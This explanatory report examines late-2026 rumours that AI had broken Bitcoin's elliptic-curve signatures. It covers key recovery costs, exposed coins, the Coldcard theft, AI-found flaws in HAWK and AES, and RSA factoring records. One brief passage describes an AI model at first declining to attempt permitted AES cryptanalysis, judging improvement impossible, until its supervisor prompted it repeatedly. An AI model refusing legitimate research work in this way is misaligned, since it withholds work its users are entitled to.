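# The November 2026 claims that AI could break Bitcoin, and the replies of Ledger's technology chief and Helius's chief executive

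## How Bitcoin's signatures work and what would count as breaking them

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose owners prove their right to spend it with digital signatures. In November 2026, rumours spread that an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory had found a way to break Bitcoin's cryptography. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of Ledger, which makes hardware wallets (devices that store cryptocurrency keys), and Mert Mumtaz, chief executive of Helius, which runs infrastructure for the Solana blockchain, rejected the rumours. On 3 December, The Wall Street Journal's *AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Fears of a Bitcoin Doomsday* (2026) described prominent figures in cryptocurrency and cybersecurity who feared that discoveries made with AI could undermine the encryption tools of digital currencies.

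Claiming that AI has broken Bitcoin is different from claiming that it could soon do so, or that it has weakened some other kind of cryptography. Which of these three claims a piece of evidence supports depends on how Bitcoin's signatures work.

### Keys and signatures

Bitcoin's blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, records amounts that someone has received but not yet spent, rather than balances in bank-style accounts. Each amount has a locking condition, and to spend it, the owner supplies a signature that matches the right public key. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly from Google's quantum computing group, therefore equates owning bitcoin with knowing a private key.

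A private key is a secret number that authorises spending, picked at random from about 2^256 values. The owner's software uses it to compute a public key, which lets anyone check the owner's signatures. The computation uses an elliptic curve called secp256k1, which consists of the pairs of whole numbers (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + 7, where the arithmetic wraps round at the prime p = 2^256 − 2^32 − 977, as hours wrap round at twelve. Any two points on the curve can be added to give a third. On a graph of the same equation in ordinary arithmetic, the line through the two points meets the curve again, and reflecting that meeting point across the horizontal axis gives the sum. To add a point to itself, the tangent at that point is used instead. The formulas for these steps also work modulo p, although the points no longer form a smooth curve.

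Everyone uses the same agreed point, G. If the private key is d, the public key is P = d·G, the sum of d copies of G. Finding d from P is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, and the security of Bitcoin's signatures depends on how hard that problem is.

Bitcoin has two signature schemes on this curve. The older one, which most transactions still use, is ECDSA (the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm). An upgrade of 2021 named Taproot added Schnorr signatures, and Taproot outputs accounted for about a fifth of transactions in 2025 by the count of Babbush and colleagues. Schnorr is the easier of the two to follow. As Wuille, Nick and Ruffing (2020), in *Schnorr Signatures for secp256k1*, specify it, leaving aside details of encoding, the signer

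1. picks a fresh secret number k and computes the point R = k·G;
2. hashes R, the public key and the message together to get a number e;
3. computes s = k + e·d, wrapping round at the number of points on the curve, and publishes R and s.

Anyone can then check, without knowing d, that s·G = R + e·P. The equation holds because s·G equals k·G + e·d·G, which is R + e·P. ECDSA combines the same elements differently. If h is the hash of the message and r is the x-coordinate of R, the signer publishes r and s = (h + r·d)/k, and the checker confirms that the point (h/s)·G + (r/s)·P has x-coordinate r.

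An efficient solution to the discrete logarithm problem would break both schemes, since anyone who has d can sign anything. Wuille and colleagues cite a proof that forging Schnorr signatures is as hard as computing discrete logarithms if the hash function is treated as ideal, whereas the best proofs for ECDSA need stronger assumptions. In theory, then, someone could forge ECDSA signatures without recovering any key, though no method for doing so is publicly known.

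SHA-256, the other piece of cryptography that comes up in these arguments, is a hash function, not a signature scheme. It turns any input into a 256-bit output, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from it. Miners, who add blocks of transactions to Bitcoin's ledger, search for a number that brings a block's hash below a threshold, which takes the network about ten minutes on average. Most address types also use SHA-256, usually followed by a second hash function, to hide a public key until its owner spends the coins.

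Stone (2026), in *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?*, says that breaking SHA-256 would not let anyone take people's coins. This is right for addresses, because a thief who worked back from an address to its public key would still need a valid signature. Joe Burnett of the Bitcoin investment company Strive made the same argument on 29 November, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC)’s Two Cryptographic Layers Could Buy Time if AI Threatens Them* (2026). As a general rule, the claim is a little too simple, because signers sign the hash of a transaction and the security proofs depend on the hash function being secure. But the dispute in autumn 2026 was mainly about whether someone could derive a private key from a public one.

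### A key pair small enough to check by hand

Put 17 in place of the enormous prime. The curve y² = x³ + 7 modulo 17 has 17 ordinary points and one extra "point at infinity" that plays the part of zero, 18 in all. Take G = (15, 13). To double it, one needs the slope of the tangent, 3x²/2y, which modulo 17 comes to 7. The new x is then 7² − 15 − 15 = 19, which wraps round to 2, and the new y is 7 × (15 − 2) − 13 = 78, which wraps round to 10. So 2·G = (2, 10). Carrying on in this way gives the first eleven multiples:

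| Multiple | Point | Multiple | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1·G | (15, 13) | 7·G | (10, 15) |
| 2·G | (2, 10) | 8·G | (1, 12) |
| 3·G | (8, 3) | 9·G | (3, 0) |
| 4·G | (12, 1) | 10·G | (1, 5) |
| 5·G | (6, 6) | 11·G | (10, 2) |
| 6·G | (5, 8) | | |

Suppose the private key is 11. Since 11 = 8 + 2 + 1, its owner can compute the public key, (10, 2), with three doublings (to 2·G, 4·G and 8·G) and two additions. Someone who sees only (10, 2) can't tell how far along the table it lies, because the coordinates follow no order that would show this. The simplest way to find the private key is to add G repeatedly until (10, 2) appears, which takes ten additions.

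Five steps against ten is no protection, of course. But the two numbers grow very differently. With a 256-bit key the owner needs at most about 510 doublings and additions, while the walk through the list has up to 2^256 entries. (The real curve also has a prime number of points, which 18 is not. That closes off a shortcut available when the number of points splits into small factors.)

The toy key can also sign a message. If k = 5, then R = (6, 6). Suppose the hash is e = 3. Then s = 5 + 3 × 11 = 38, which wraps around at 18 to 2. To check the signature, a verifier computes 2·G = (2, 10), then adds R to 3·P = (8, 14), which also gives (2, 10). The results match, so the signature is valid, and the verifier never used the private key, 11.

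### What the search costs

There are faster methods than trying each value of d in turn. Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, summarise the standard argument about "generic" algorithms, which use only the curve's addition rule. Such an algorithm yields information about d only when two of the points it has computed are the same. After W additions it has W + 2 points, counting G and P. These make roughly W²/2 pairs, each of which can match for at most one value of d, so covering 2^256 candidates requires W to be about 2^128. Known collision searches need close to this many additions, and they are the best public classical attack on secp256k1. Wuille and colleagues likewise give 128 bits as the security target.

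2^128 is about 3.4 × 10^38. One or more machines performing a total of 10^18 point additions a second would need about 3.4 × 10^20 seconds to do that many, or roughly 10^13 years, several hundred times the age of the universe.

The square-root limit has been proved only for generic algorithms. Nobody has proved that a faster algorithm, one that exploits the coordinates or some hidden structure of the curve, cannot exist. People believe there is none because able researchers have looked for decades and found nothing. That is good evidence, but it comes from human effort, so a rumour that AI had found such an algorithm was not absurd on its face.

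Cryptographers classify algorithms by how the number of steps grows with n, the length of the input in bits. In polynomial time, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. In exponential time, it grows like 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero, as in collision search, which takes about 2^(n/2) steps. In subexponential time, it grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every such c, though people usually use the term only for algorithms that take longer than polynomial time.

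| Class | Example | Steps at 256 bits | Steps at 512 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | n³ | about 17 million | about 134 million |
| Subexponential | 2^√n | about 66,000 | about 6.5 million |
| Exponential | 2^(n/2) | about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 1.2 × 10^77 |

Doubling the key length multiplies the first row by 8, the second by about 100 and the third by more than 10^38. A polynomial-time method for key recovery would therefore normally mean a break at any practical key size, because longer keys would slow the owner down nearly as much as the attacker. The classes describe how the number of steps grows, not how many steps an attack takes at a given key size. At 256 bits, the table's subexponential example takes fewer steps than the polynomial one, and it only becomes slower at somewhat under 1,000 bits. An algorithm that took n^16 steps would run in polynomial time, but at n = 256 it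 would take exactly 2^128 steps, no better than existing methods. Algorithms with such large exponents are rare, but knowing only that a rumoured attack is "polynomial" isn't enough to work out its running time.

On 25 November, The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation of a polynomial-time factoring algorithm at OpenAI or Anthropic, the two laboratories in the rumours. It treated some Google papers on subexponential methods as a separate matter.

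### Three problems that the rumours ran together

That report was about factoring, which means finding the primes that multiply to a given number, such as 17 and 19 for 323. The security of RSA, an older encryption and signature system, depends on factoring being hard, but Bitcoin's signatures do not use RSA or depend on factoring. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions when used in cryptography. Typical lattice problems are to find a very short step between grid points or the grid point nearest to a given spot. The main US standards for post-quantum cryptography (systems that run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist quantum ones) are based on these problems. A way to solve them would not affect today's Bitcoin signatures, though it could matter for their eventual replacements.

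No published method turns a fast factoring algorithm into a fast way to recover secp256k1 keys. The number field sieve is the fastest publicly known classical method for factoring large general numbers, though it is slower than polynomial time. A close relative computes discrete logarithms among whole numbers modulo a prime, but neither has weakened curves such as secp256k1. Babbush and colleagues note that elliptic-curve keys are almost an order of magnitude smaller than RSA keys of similar strength. Keys that short would be insecure if the factoring methods worked on curves.

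For some curves, an operation called a pairing can move discrete logarithms into ordinary modular arithmetic, where the sieve applies. But the pairing is efficient only on suitable curves, and secp256k1 is not one of them, according to the same paper.

Still, Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm solves both factoring and curve logarithms with essentially the same idea, which is to find a hidden repeating pattern. A classical factoring method that found the same pattern by other means might well extend to curves, but one that relied on particular properties of whole numbers probably would not. The sieve, for example, relies on a good supply of numbers with only small prime factors. Nobody can tell which kind a claimed method is without seeing the algorithm. A confirmed factoring breakthrough would therefore be a reason to worry about Bitcoin, but far from proof that anyone had broken it.

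The known link between lattices and secp256k1 is weaker. Guang and colleagues use a lattice technique in their work on the curve, but only to assemble a key from information supplied by many short quantum computations. No public result shows how to use progress on the lattice problems behind the US standards to get a private key from a public key alone.

A practical, fast method for solving every problem whose answers are quick to check would break all three at once, but nobody has published one.

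### What Shor's algorithm would do

Shor's algorithm already factors in polynomial time on a quantum computer, so a rumour of polynomial-time factoring is news only if it concerns ordinary computers. The quantum threat to Bitcoin is separate and better understood. In outline, a quantum computer prepares a superposition of many pairs of numbers a and b, computes a·G − b·P across the superposition, applies a transform that brings out the pattern in those sums, and measures the result. An ordinary computer then works out d from the measurement.

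No existing quantum computer is large enough to break Bitcoin's signatures. Babbush and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates would be enough to break secp256k1, as would 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. (A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit built from many physical qubits, and Toffoli gates are the logic operations that dominate the running time.) On superconducting hardware, that means fewer than half a million physical qubits. According to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), the devices of 2026 have roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and experimenters have demonstrated at most about a hundred logical ones. The theoretical requirements are still changing. In November, Guang and colleagues showed how to replace one long computation with 102 shorter ones, each using 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million gates. This makes each run less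 demanding but raises the total work nearly ninefold over their baseline.

Shor's algorithm does not help against SHA-256. Another quantum method, Grover's algorithm, speeds up searches in general, but this does not mean that quantum computers will take over mining, as people sometimes conclude. Babbush and colleagues consider an unrealistically favourable case in which a quantum computer evaluates SHA-256 in a single microsecond. It would mine at 0.25 trillion hashes a second, compared with about 110 trillion for one popular mining machine.

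### Exposed keys and hashed addresses

An attacker needs a public key to start from, whether they use a quantum computer or a new classical algorithm. For many coins, the public key is still hidden behind a hash. A key that is already visible on the blockchain is called an exposed key, and its coins lack that protection. Keys become exposed in two main ways.

Some types of Bitcoin output expose the public key by design. The earliest type records the key itself, and about 1.7 million bitcoin (BTC) still sit in such outputs, including mining rewards from the time of Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous founder. Taproot, a later type, also records a key. The other common address types record only a hash of the key. The first time an owner spends from such an address, the transaction reveals the public key, and any coins that stay there or arrive later lose the hash's protection.

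Glassnode's estimates of the bitcoin behind exposed keys rose during 2026. The blockchain data firm's May report, *Measuring Bitcoin's Quantum-Exposed Supply*, found 6.04 million BTC, or 30.2% of the supply issued so far. In October Stone cited a count of 6.26 million, about 31%, from the firm's co-founder. Jones (2026), in *Bitcoin Quantum Risk*, reported that the firm's 10 November update gave 7.12 million BTC, or 35.4%. Address reuse accounted for 25.8 percentage points of that and exposure by design for the other 9.6, the same share as in May, so the whole increase came from how people and exchanges handle their addresses. Exposed coins at exchanges alone rose from about 8% of supply to 11.6%. Owners can undo this kind of exposure by moving coins to a fresh address, but the founder's coins can't be moved this way if nobody holds their keys any more.

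Other counts are lower or higher. EconoTimes' *About 6.9 Million Bitcoin Are Held at Addresses With Exposed Public Keys* (2026) also cites an estimate of about 6 million from the research firm Bernstein, and EconoTimes' *Grayscale Says Quantum Advances Could Accelerate Crypto’s Shift to Post-Quantum Security* (2026) reports about 7.2 million from the asset manager Grayscale. These counts measure how many coins an attacker could target, not whether an attack exists.

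A hash protects coins only until their owner tries to spend them. Every spending transaction reveals a public key and then waits about ten minutes, on average, for a block. An attacker who could find the private key in that time could send a rival transaction with a higher fee. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a quantum computer needing nine minutes per key would succeed just under 41% of the time, assuming an uncongested network. An attack that took a week would be too slow for this, but it would still work against keys that were already exposed.

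### What would demonstrate a break

Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, warned of a break in October. Stone reports that he meant recovering one private key in about a week on existing hardware. At the generous speed of 10^18 steps a second, a week allows about 2^79 steps, so a new algorithm would have to beat collision search by a factor of 2^49, or some 560 trillion. Academic cryptographers use the word "break" more broadly and may call a scheme broken once any attack beats its design strength. A method that took 2^110 steps would be a major result by that standard, but it would still need about 40 million years per key at the same speed.

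The simplest way to demonstrate a break is to solve a public challenge by producing the private key for a public key that somebody else chose. Anyone can check the answer with one multiplication, and the answer doesn't reveal the method. Small solved instances prove little about a classical breakthrough, because collision search can break a 128-bit curve in about 2^64 steps, which takes 18 seconds at the speed assumed above. They could mean more for quantum computers. Researchers have proposed a series of challenges from 6 bits to 256, but Babbush and colleagues warn that a machine able to solve the 32-bit challenge might solve the full-size problem soon afterwards, too soon for the series to serve as an early warning.

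A forged signature would also count as a break, provided the claimant doesn't own the key and someone else picks the message. The second condition is needed because ECDSA lets anyone construct numbers that look like a valid signature on a hash belonging to no known message. To meet the first condition without touching anyone's money, a challenger can hash a well-known phrase and treat the result as an x-coordinate. If the curve has a point there, as it does for about half of all values, that point can be used as the public key. Nobody knows its private key, so a valid signature on a message the challenger chose would be very hard to explain any other way.

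Coins moving out of old addresses are much weaker evidence, because their owners may have moved them. EconoTimes reported that at least 2,350 BTC left pre-2011 holdings around the start of December and went to destinations that hide the spending conditions behind hashes, as a cautious owner would do. Even a real theft may come from faulty software rather than a break in the mathematics of the curve. Wuille and colleagues warn that a signer who reuses the secret number k can leak the private key.

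The remaining possibility is a proof that others can check. Usually this is a published algorithm with an argument for its running time. But a laboratory that wanted to keep the algorithm secret could offer a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that a statement is true while revealing almost nothing else. Babbush and colleagues did this for their own quantum estimates. They committed to a secret circuit by publishing its hash, had a program test the circuit's point additions on 9,000 random inputs, and released a proof that the test had succeeded. The danger of publishing an attack is therefore a poor excuse for offering no evidence. A laboratory might have other reasons to keep quiet, though, so readers cannot conclude from its silence that it has found nothing.

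Alex Thorn, head of research at the digital-asset company Galaxy, applied a similar standard to the online claims in late November. According to EconoTimes, he found no supporting paper, laboratory announcement or verifiable demonstration.

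## January to September 2026: AI finds wallet bugs, helps factor RSA numbers and weakens a signature scheme

Thorn found no evidence of a break in November, but the rumours were easier to believe after a year in which AI had repeatedly been linked to security failures. Some came from faulty software, one from a signature scheme whose design was weaker than its inventors thought, and others from RSA numbers short enough to factor with the computing power used. Of these kinds of failure, only a design weakness would let an attacker work out private keys across Bitcoin, and it would have to be in secp256k1 itself. Nobody published such a weakness.

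### Google's quantum paper and the two executives

Before the summer, discussion of Bitcoin's cryptography was mostly about quantum computers. The Google paper by Babbush and colleagues lowered the estimated number of qubits needed to break ECDSA. Guillemet soon responded in an interview with Raymond, *Charles Guillemet (Ledger): "Trust in cryptography is eroded, blockchains must migrate now"*. He said that researchers had mostly studied Shor's algorithm as an attack on RSA, and that Google had now described a more efficient version for elliptic curves.

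In a podcast on 9 June, which Ledger's *Quantum Is Not Here Yet. The Trust Problem Is* (2026) summarises, he argued that people could lose trust in the cryptography before any machine defeated it. When he said "migrate now", he did not mean that a break was close. He also noted that NIST, the US standards agency, wants critical systems to move to post-quantum cryptography by 2030. Two of the six years in that timetable had gone, he said, and most of the industry had done very little.

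If Ledger's summary is right, AI also helped to shrink the quantum computer that an attack would need. Google kept its circuits secret and released a zero-knowledge proof instead. According to the summary, outside developers used the program that checks the proof to score the output of large language models, trained the models to raise the score, and beat Google's result within days. The summary gives no names or figures.

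The same summary states that AI "does not change the underlying mathematics" behind classical cryptography and cannot break it by brute force. The second claim is right, since 2^128 steps are out of reach for any program, including an AI system. But someone who finds a new algorithm can break a scheme without brute force and without changing any mathematics. Seven weeks later, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a result of this kind.

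Guillemet was more worried about software. In April he said that AI was making attacks on crypto software cheaper. By 25 June, in Ledger's *AI, Quantum Computing & the Coming Security Catastrophe* (2026), he said that the cost of finding vulnerabilities was heading towards zero. He argued that defenders rely on an attack costing more than it brings in, which stops being true if a few prompts can replace months of specialist labour. Cryptocurrency is especially at risk because a successful attacker gets money straight away.

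Mumtaz had called quantum computing an existential threat, and in June he asked for aerospace-grade engineering. His company, Helius, sells developers servers and data services that connect their applications to the Solana blockchain. Like Bitcoin, Solana signs transactions using an elliptic curve, though a different one, and an ordinary Solana address is itself a public key rather than a hash of one. A general method for solving elliptic-curve logarithms would therefore harm his customers at least as much as Bitcoin's users.

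Ledger's interests are more mixed. Its wallets keep private keys off phones and computers that attackers might control, so warnings about cheap software attacks help to sell them. The page that reports Guillemet's June warning calls a device like Ledger's a "baseline requirement" for significant holdings, and a banner on it invites owners of other hardware wallets to switch. But no device can protect a private key that an attacker can calculate from the public key, so Ledger would lose business if people came to believe that Bitcoin's signatures had failed. Both men therefore had commercial as well as technical reasons to reject the autumn rumours. That doesn't make them wrong, but their word alone isn't enough to show that the rumours were false.

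### Coldcard, Zcash and faulty software

On 29 July, thieves began emptying wallets created on the Coldcard, a Bitcoin-only hardware wallet that competes with Ledger's. ThaiCERT's *Coldcard Hardware Wallet Vulnerability Linked to Bitcoin Theft* (2026) puts the first wave at 1,082.65 BTC, worth about $70.2 million, taken from 1,196 addresses in 41 minutes. On 3 August, Fortune (2026) reported losses of $116 million. On 5 August, Decrypt's *The AI threat to Bitcoin wallets* (2026) put them at about $130 million, or about 2,000 BTC at that day's price.

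The thieves exploited a flaw in how wallets were created, so they did not need to break any signatures. A wallet starts from a random number, writes it out as a list of words called a recovery phrase, and derives private keys from it. In March 2021 Coinkite, the Canadian company behind Coldcard, introduced a bug in its devices' built-in software (firmware) that made wallets take this number from a predictable software generator instead of the chip's hardware one. Bitcoin Optech (2026), a newsletter on Bitcoin's technical development, reported that wallets created on the Mk3 model with that firmware or any later version were at risk, and that other models might be too.

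A private key can look like any other 256-bit number and still come from a fairly short list of possibilities. Anyone who can reproduce the list has the private keys. They don't need to see a public key first, so hashed addresses give no protection, and the network accepts their signatures because they are valid.

Nobody has shown that AI found the bug. Guillemet told Decrypt that the attackers had used AI to find a flaw that had been in public code for more than five years, but the newsletter gives no evidence for this, and he was talking about a competitor's product. Coinkite suggested only that AI may have helped someone examine old firmware. The law firm Irwin Mitchell knew of no evidence establishing how the attackers found the flaw. When Fortune reported on the theft, investigators had not linked it to any particular group, so nobody could examine a suspect's tools.

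Coinkite had also run its own AI review of the firmware, which missed the bug, according to *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), an AI-written entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). This doesn't show that a better tool would also have missed it, particularly as the fault lay in how separate software components worked together. The timing fits Guillemet's explanation, since the bug went unnoticed for years and came to light just as AI tools became good at this work. But a patient person could also have found it by reading the public code.

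There is firmer evidence that AI can find bugs of this general kind than guesses about what unknown thieves did. An AI-assisted audit found one in Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide payment details. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) also reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use for encryption. These vulnerabilities were programmers' mistakes in implementing sound algorithms.

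In the week after the Coldcard theft, Decrypt reported that Boltz, a service that moves bitcoin between networks, had shut down indefinitely because of a "steady rise" in AI-assisted probing of its systems. Guillemet's warning about cheaper attacks therefore looked well founded by August, whether or not AI found the Coldcard bug. But bugs in wallets and services do not affect how hard it is to get a private key from a public key.

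### HAWK and a flaw in the design

Anthropic's announcement on 28 July, the day before the Coldcard theft, was more relevant to that question. Mythos Preview had found a weakness in the mathematics of HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate in a NIST competition for additional post-quantum signatures and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

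Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for its models. The supervising researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another pursued it and made it work.

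The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, so its keys would have to be twice as large to restore the original security. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, and the method still takes exponential time. Nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems, and Anthropic states that the attack does not affect other lattice schemes. HAWK's designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

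Anthropic sells access to Claude and has an interest in advertising what Claude can do. But Anthropic released code for the attack that others can run to check the result.

The attack on HAWK is "still exponential", but an exponential attack can be fast enough to use. If someone halved the exponent of the best attack on Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1, from 2^128 to 2^64, the new attack would also be exponential, yet at 10^18 steps a second it would recover a key in well under a minute. The HAWK attack doesn't weaken Bitcoin's curve, because it depends on a feature of HAWK's lattice. It does show that an AI system could find a large mathematical weakness that specialists had missed, so after July nobody could dismiss a similar claim about another scheme just because the discovery was credited to an AI.

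How far this applies to Bitcoin depends partly on how much scrutiny a scheme has already had. Cryptographers expect some candidates in such competitions to fail. An earlier one, SIKE, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. The elliptic-curve problem behind Bitcoin's signatures has withstood attack since the 1980s. That makes it more like AES, the standard data-encryption cipher NIST adopted in 2001, than these candidates.

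Anthropic also tried Mythos Preview on AES, again at a cost of about $100,000. The model sped up the best attack on a weakened version, with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, by a factor of 200 to 800. The improved attack is still completely impractical, since it requires the encryption of about 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, and it does not break the full cipher. The model made a huge gain against HAWK, a young design, but only a modest one against a simplified version of AES, which is older. This is some reason to expect secp256k1 to hold up better than HAWK, though two results from one model are weak evidence. Anthropic warned against assuming that progress would stop there. It said language models had gone in one year from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that years of expert review had missed.

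The model took about a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. At first the model had declined to try, on the grounds that an improvement was impossible, and its supervisor had to prompt it repeatedly to look for something new.

Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and had given advance copies of its findings to the US government and to companies before it published. It had therefore kept a real cryptographic attack confidential for at least four weeks, for good reasons. This precedent made rumours of another secret result more believable when they began in the autumn, but it was not evidence that they were true.

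### RSA-260 and RSA-896

Two factoring records followed in September. The numbers came from a list of challenges that the company RSA Security began in 1991, and each was the product of two secret primes. RSA-260 is named for its 260 decimal digits (862 bits), while RSA-896 is named for its 896 bits.

Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a factor of RSA-260 on 3 September. Anyone could confirm it by division, but at first he only joked about pencil and paper and did not explain how he had found it. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* supposed that he had tried primes at random, apparently without AI. Random guessing could not have worked, because there are more than 10^127 primes of the right length.

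Lu published the real explanation on 9 September. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, kjfriedo's Slovak summary of that explanation, says Lu used the number field sieve, running a heavily optimised version of an existing open-source program on graphics processors (GPUs). Cognition's Devin AI coding agents helped to write and speed up the code, tune the settings and organise the computation. The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days over roughly two weeks, at an estimated cost of $414,000. Lu reckoned that his sieving, the longest stage, was about ten times cheaper than in the best publicly known work, and he stressed that he had found no new mathematical attack on RSA.

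On 19 September Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored RSA-896 with Claude. Weis (2026) gives the two 135-digit primes in *RSA-896*. As a partial check, their last three digits, 919 and 489, multiply to 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Ivezic adds that the GPUs were idle.

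The computing times also suggest good use of a known method. RSA-896 is about 2.6 times as hard to factor as RSA-260, according to the standard formula for the sieve. Weis used about 2.2 times as much GPU time as Lu, which is close, allowing for differences in hardware and code. A new algorithm might have caused a much larger departure from the formula.

RSA-2048, a size in common use, is still far from being factored. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous monitoring site, estimates that factoring it would be about 3.5 × 10^10 times as hard as factoring RSA-896 with the same method. That would take about a trillion GPU-years, or a million years on a million GPUs. Even if engineers could achieve Lu's tenfold saving across the whole computation, they would have to repeat it more than ten times to make RSA-2048 as easy to factor as RSA-896. These figures are rough because they come from a formula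 for how running time grows and leave out practical limits such as memory. They would also no longer apply if someone found a faster algorithm, as the rumours later alleged someone had.

Shorter RSA keys have a smaller safety margin. By the same formula, a 1,024-bit number is only about 30 times as hard to factor as RSA-896. That would take roughly 900 GPU-years, which a large company could afford, so any old system that still relies on keys of that length is at serious risk.

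The records matter much less for Bitcoin. Cook's *New RSA number factored* puts the security of an 862-bit RSA key at 74 bits, meaning that an attack takes about 2^74 steps. Collision search on secp256k1 takes about 2^128 steps, 18 quadrillion times as many, and the sieve can't speed it up. AI agents might also help engineers run that search faster, but a tenfold saving would only reduce the work to the equivalent of about 2^125 steps.

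## October 2026: Justin Drake's warning and the first replies

Lu and Weis had sped up a known factoring algorithm. In October people began to ask whether AI might find a new one. On 7 October Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, wrote on X, as quoted by Stone, that it was "reasonable to brace for the possibility" that ordinary computers would break ECDSA before quantum computers could, "in the worst case in months not years". Drake knew Bitcoin's curve well because he had co-written the paper by Babbush and colleagues, although that paper is about quantum attacks.

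### The mathematics behind the warning

Drake's reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. The day before his post, OpenAI had released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of these problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Of the problems, 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others by 10 October.

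The release contained no attack on elliptic curves. One of its most celebrated papers, on the Riemann zeta function, proves a limit on how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. Leech and colleagues see no practical use for it because, although it removes the element of chance from some tests of whether a number is prime, the existing tests are already fast. Testing whether a number is prime is also much easier than factoring it. Another paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately, so it shows hardness rather than providing a way to break anything. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results, though he expected some of the ideas to become useful once people understood them.

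The release was therefore evidence about what AI could do, and Drake used it that way. A month earlier, Pimpale (2026) had argued in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might overturn. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported concern among some of the world's leading cryptographers, and Stone lists Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University among those who shared Drake's worries.

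Drake described a worst case and did not say how likely it was. His wording would be consistent with even a 1% chance. Some coverage presented the worst case as a forecast, including Wise (2026), whose *Initiate 'bunker mode' to protect crypto from AI, says Justin Drake* reported a prediction that AI "will" break elliptic-curve cryptography within months. The 50% chance by 2032 that Drake has given elsewhere is for a quantum computer, according to Bankless' *Justin Drake Puts Quantum "Q-Day" Odds at 50% by 2032*.

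### What bunker mode asked of holders

Drake advised holders to move their coins to new wallets that had never signed a transaction, which he called "bunker mode". He wanted the largest holders to move first and, according to Wise, named several companies, including Binance and Robinhood. He said the coins should then stay there except in an emergency, and anyone who had to spend some should immediately move the rest to another unused wallet, ideally in the same block.

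The sweep matters because the first payment exposes any funds left under the old key. An ordinary Ethereum payment leaves the remaining balance in the same account, so the owner needs a second transaction to move it. In Bitcoin, a single transaction can pay someone and send the change to a fresh address. Wise notes that careful Bitcoin users already do this, and that in 2008 Satoshi Nakamoto recommended using a new key pair for each transaction, for privacy.

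The bunker's protection depends on the speed of the attack. An attack that took a week, as Drake had in mind, would be too slow to catch a payment before it confirmed. If an attack took only minutes, coins would be safe only until they moved. Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly objected that moving coins protects them only until they are moved again. He suggested that networks add a hash-based backup signature that would switch on if ECDSA failed. Drake accepted the underlying point, writing, "Exiting bunker mode safely will require post-AI cryptography." Bitcoin has no such cryptography in place.

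"Never signed" is also an imperfect test of whether a public key is hidden, because a new Taproot address's key is on the blockchain as soon as the address receives coins. On Solana, an ordinary address is itself a public key, so Mumtaz's customers could not hide their keys by moving their coins to new addresses.

Drake expected Nakamoto's well-known exposed coins to draw the first attacks and so protect smaller holders. Some arithmetic supports him. The oldest type of output holds about 1.7 million BTC. If each key controlled 50 BTC, the mining reward in Bitcoin's first years, there would be 34,000 such keys, and an attacker who needed a week for each would take about 650 years to break them all. But smaller holders would have much less protection if the attacker had many clusters, or if work on one key reduced the work needed for the next.

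### Disagreement about the evidence

Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at the exchange Coinbase, replied that there was "no evidence whatsoever" that the mathematics behind elliptic curves had weakened. He called the alarm FUD (fear, uncertainty and doubt). Lucien Bourdon, an analyst at the hardware-wallet maker Trezor, also said that no credible published research had undermined the mathematics of ECDSA. Both were right about this, and Drake had not disputed it.

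Whether this is an adequate answer to him depends on how much warning a break would give. The public had no evidence of HAWK's weakness either until Anthropic published its attack. A new algorithm can appear suddenly, so the absence of earlier signs of weakness is only limited reassurance. It is stronger reassurance for secp256k1 than it was for HAWK, which is a much newer design.

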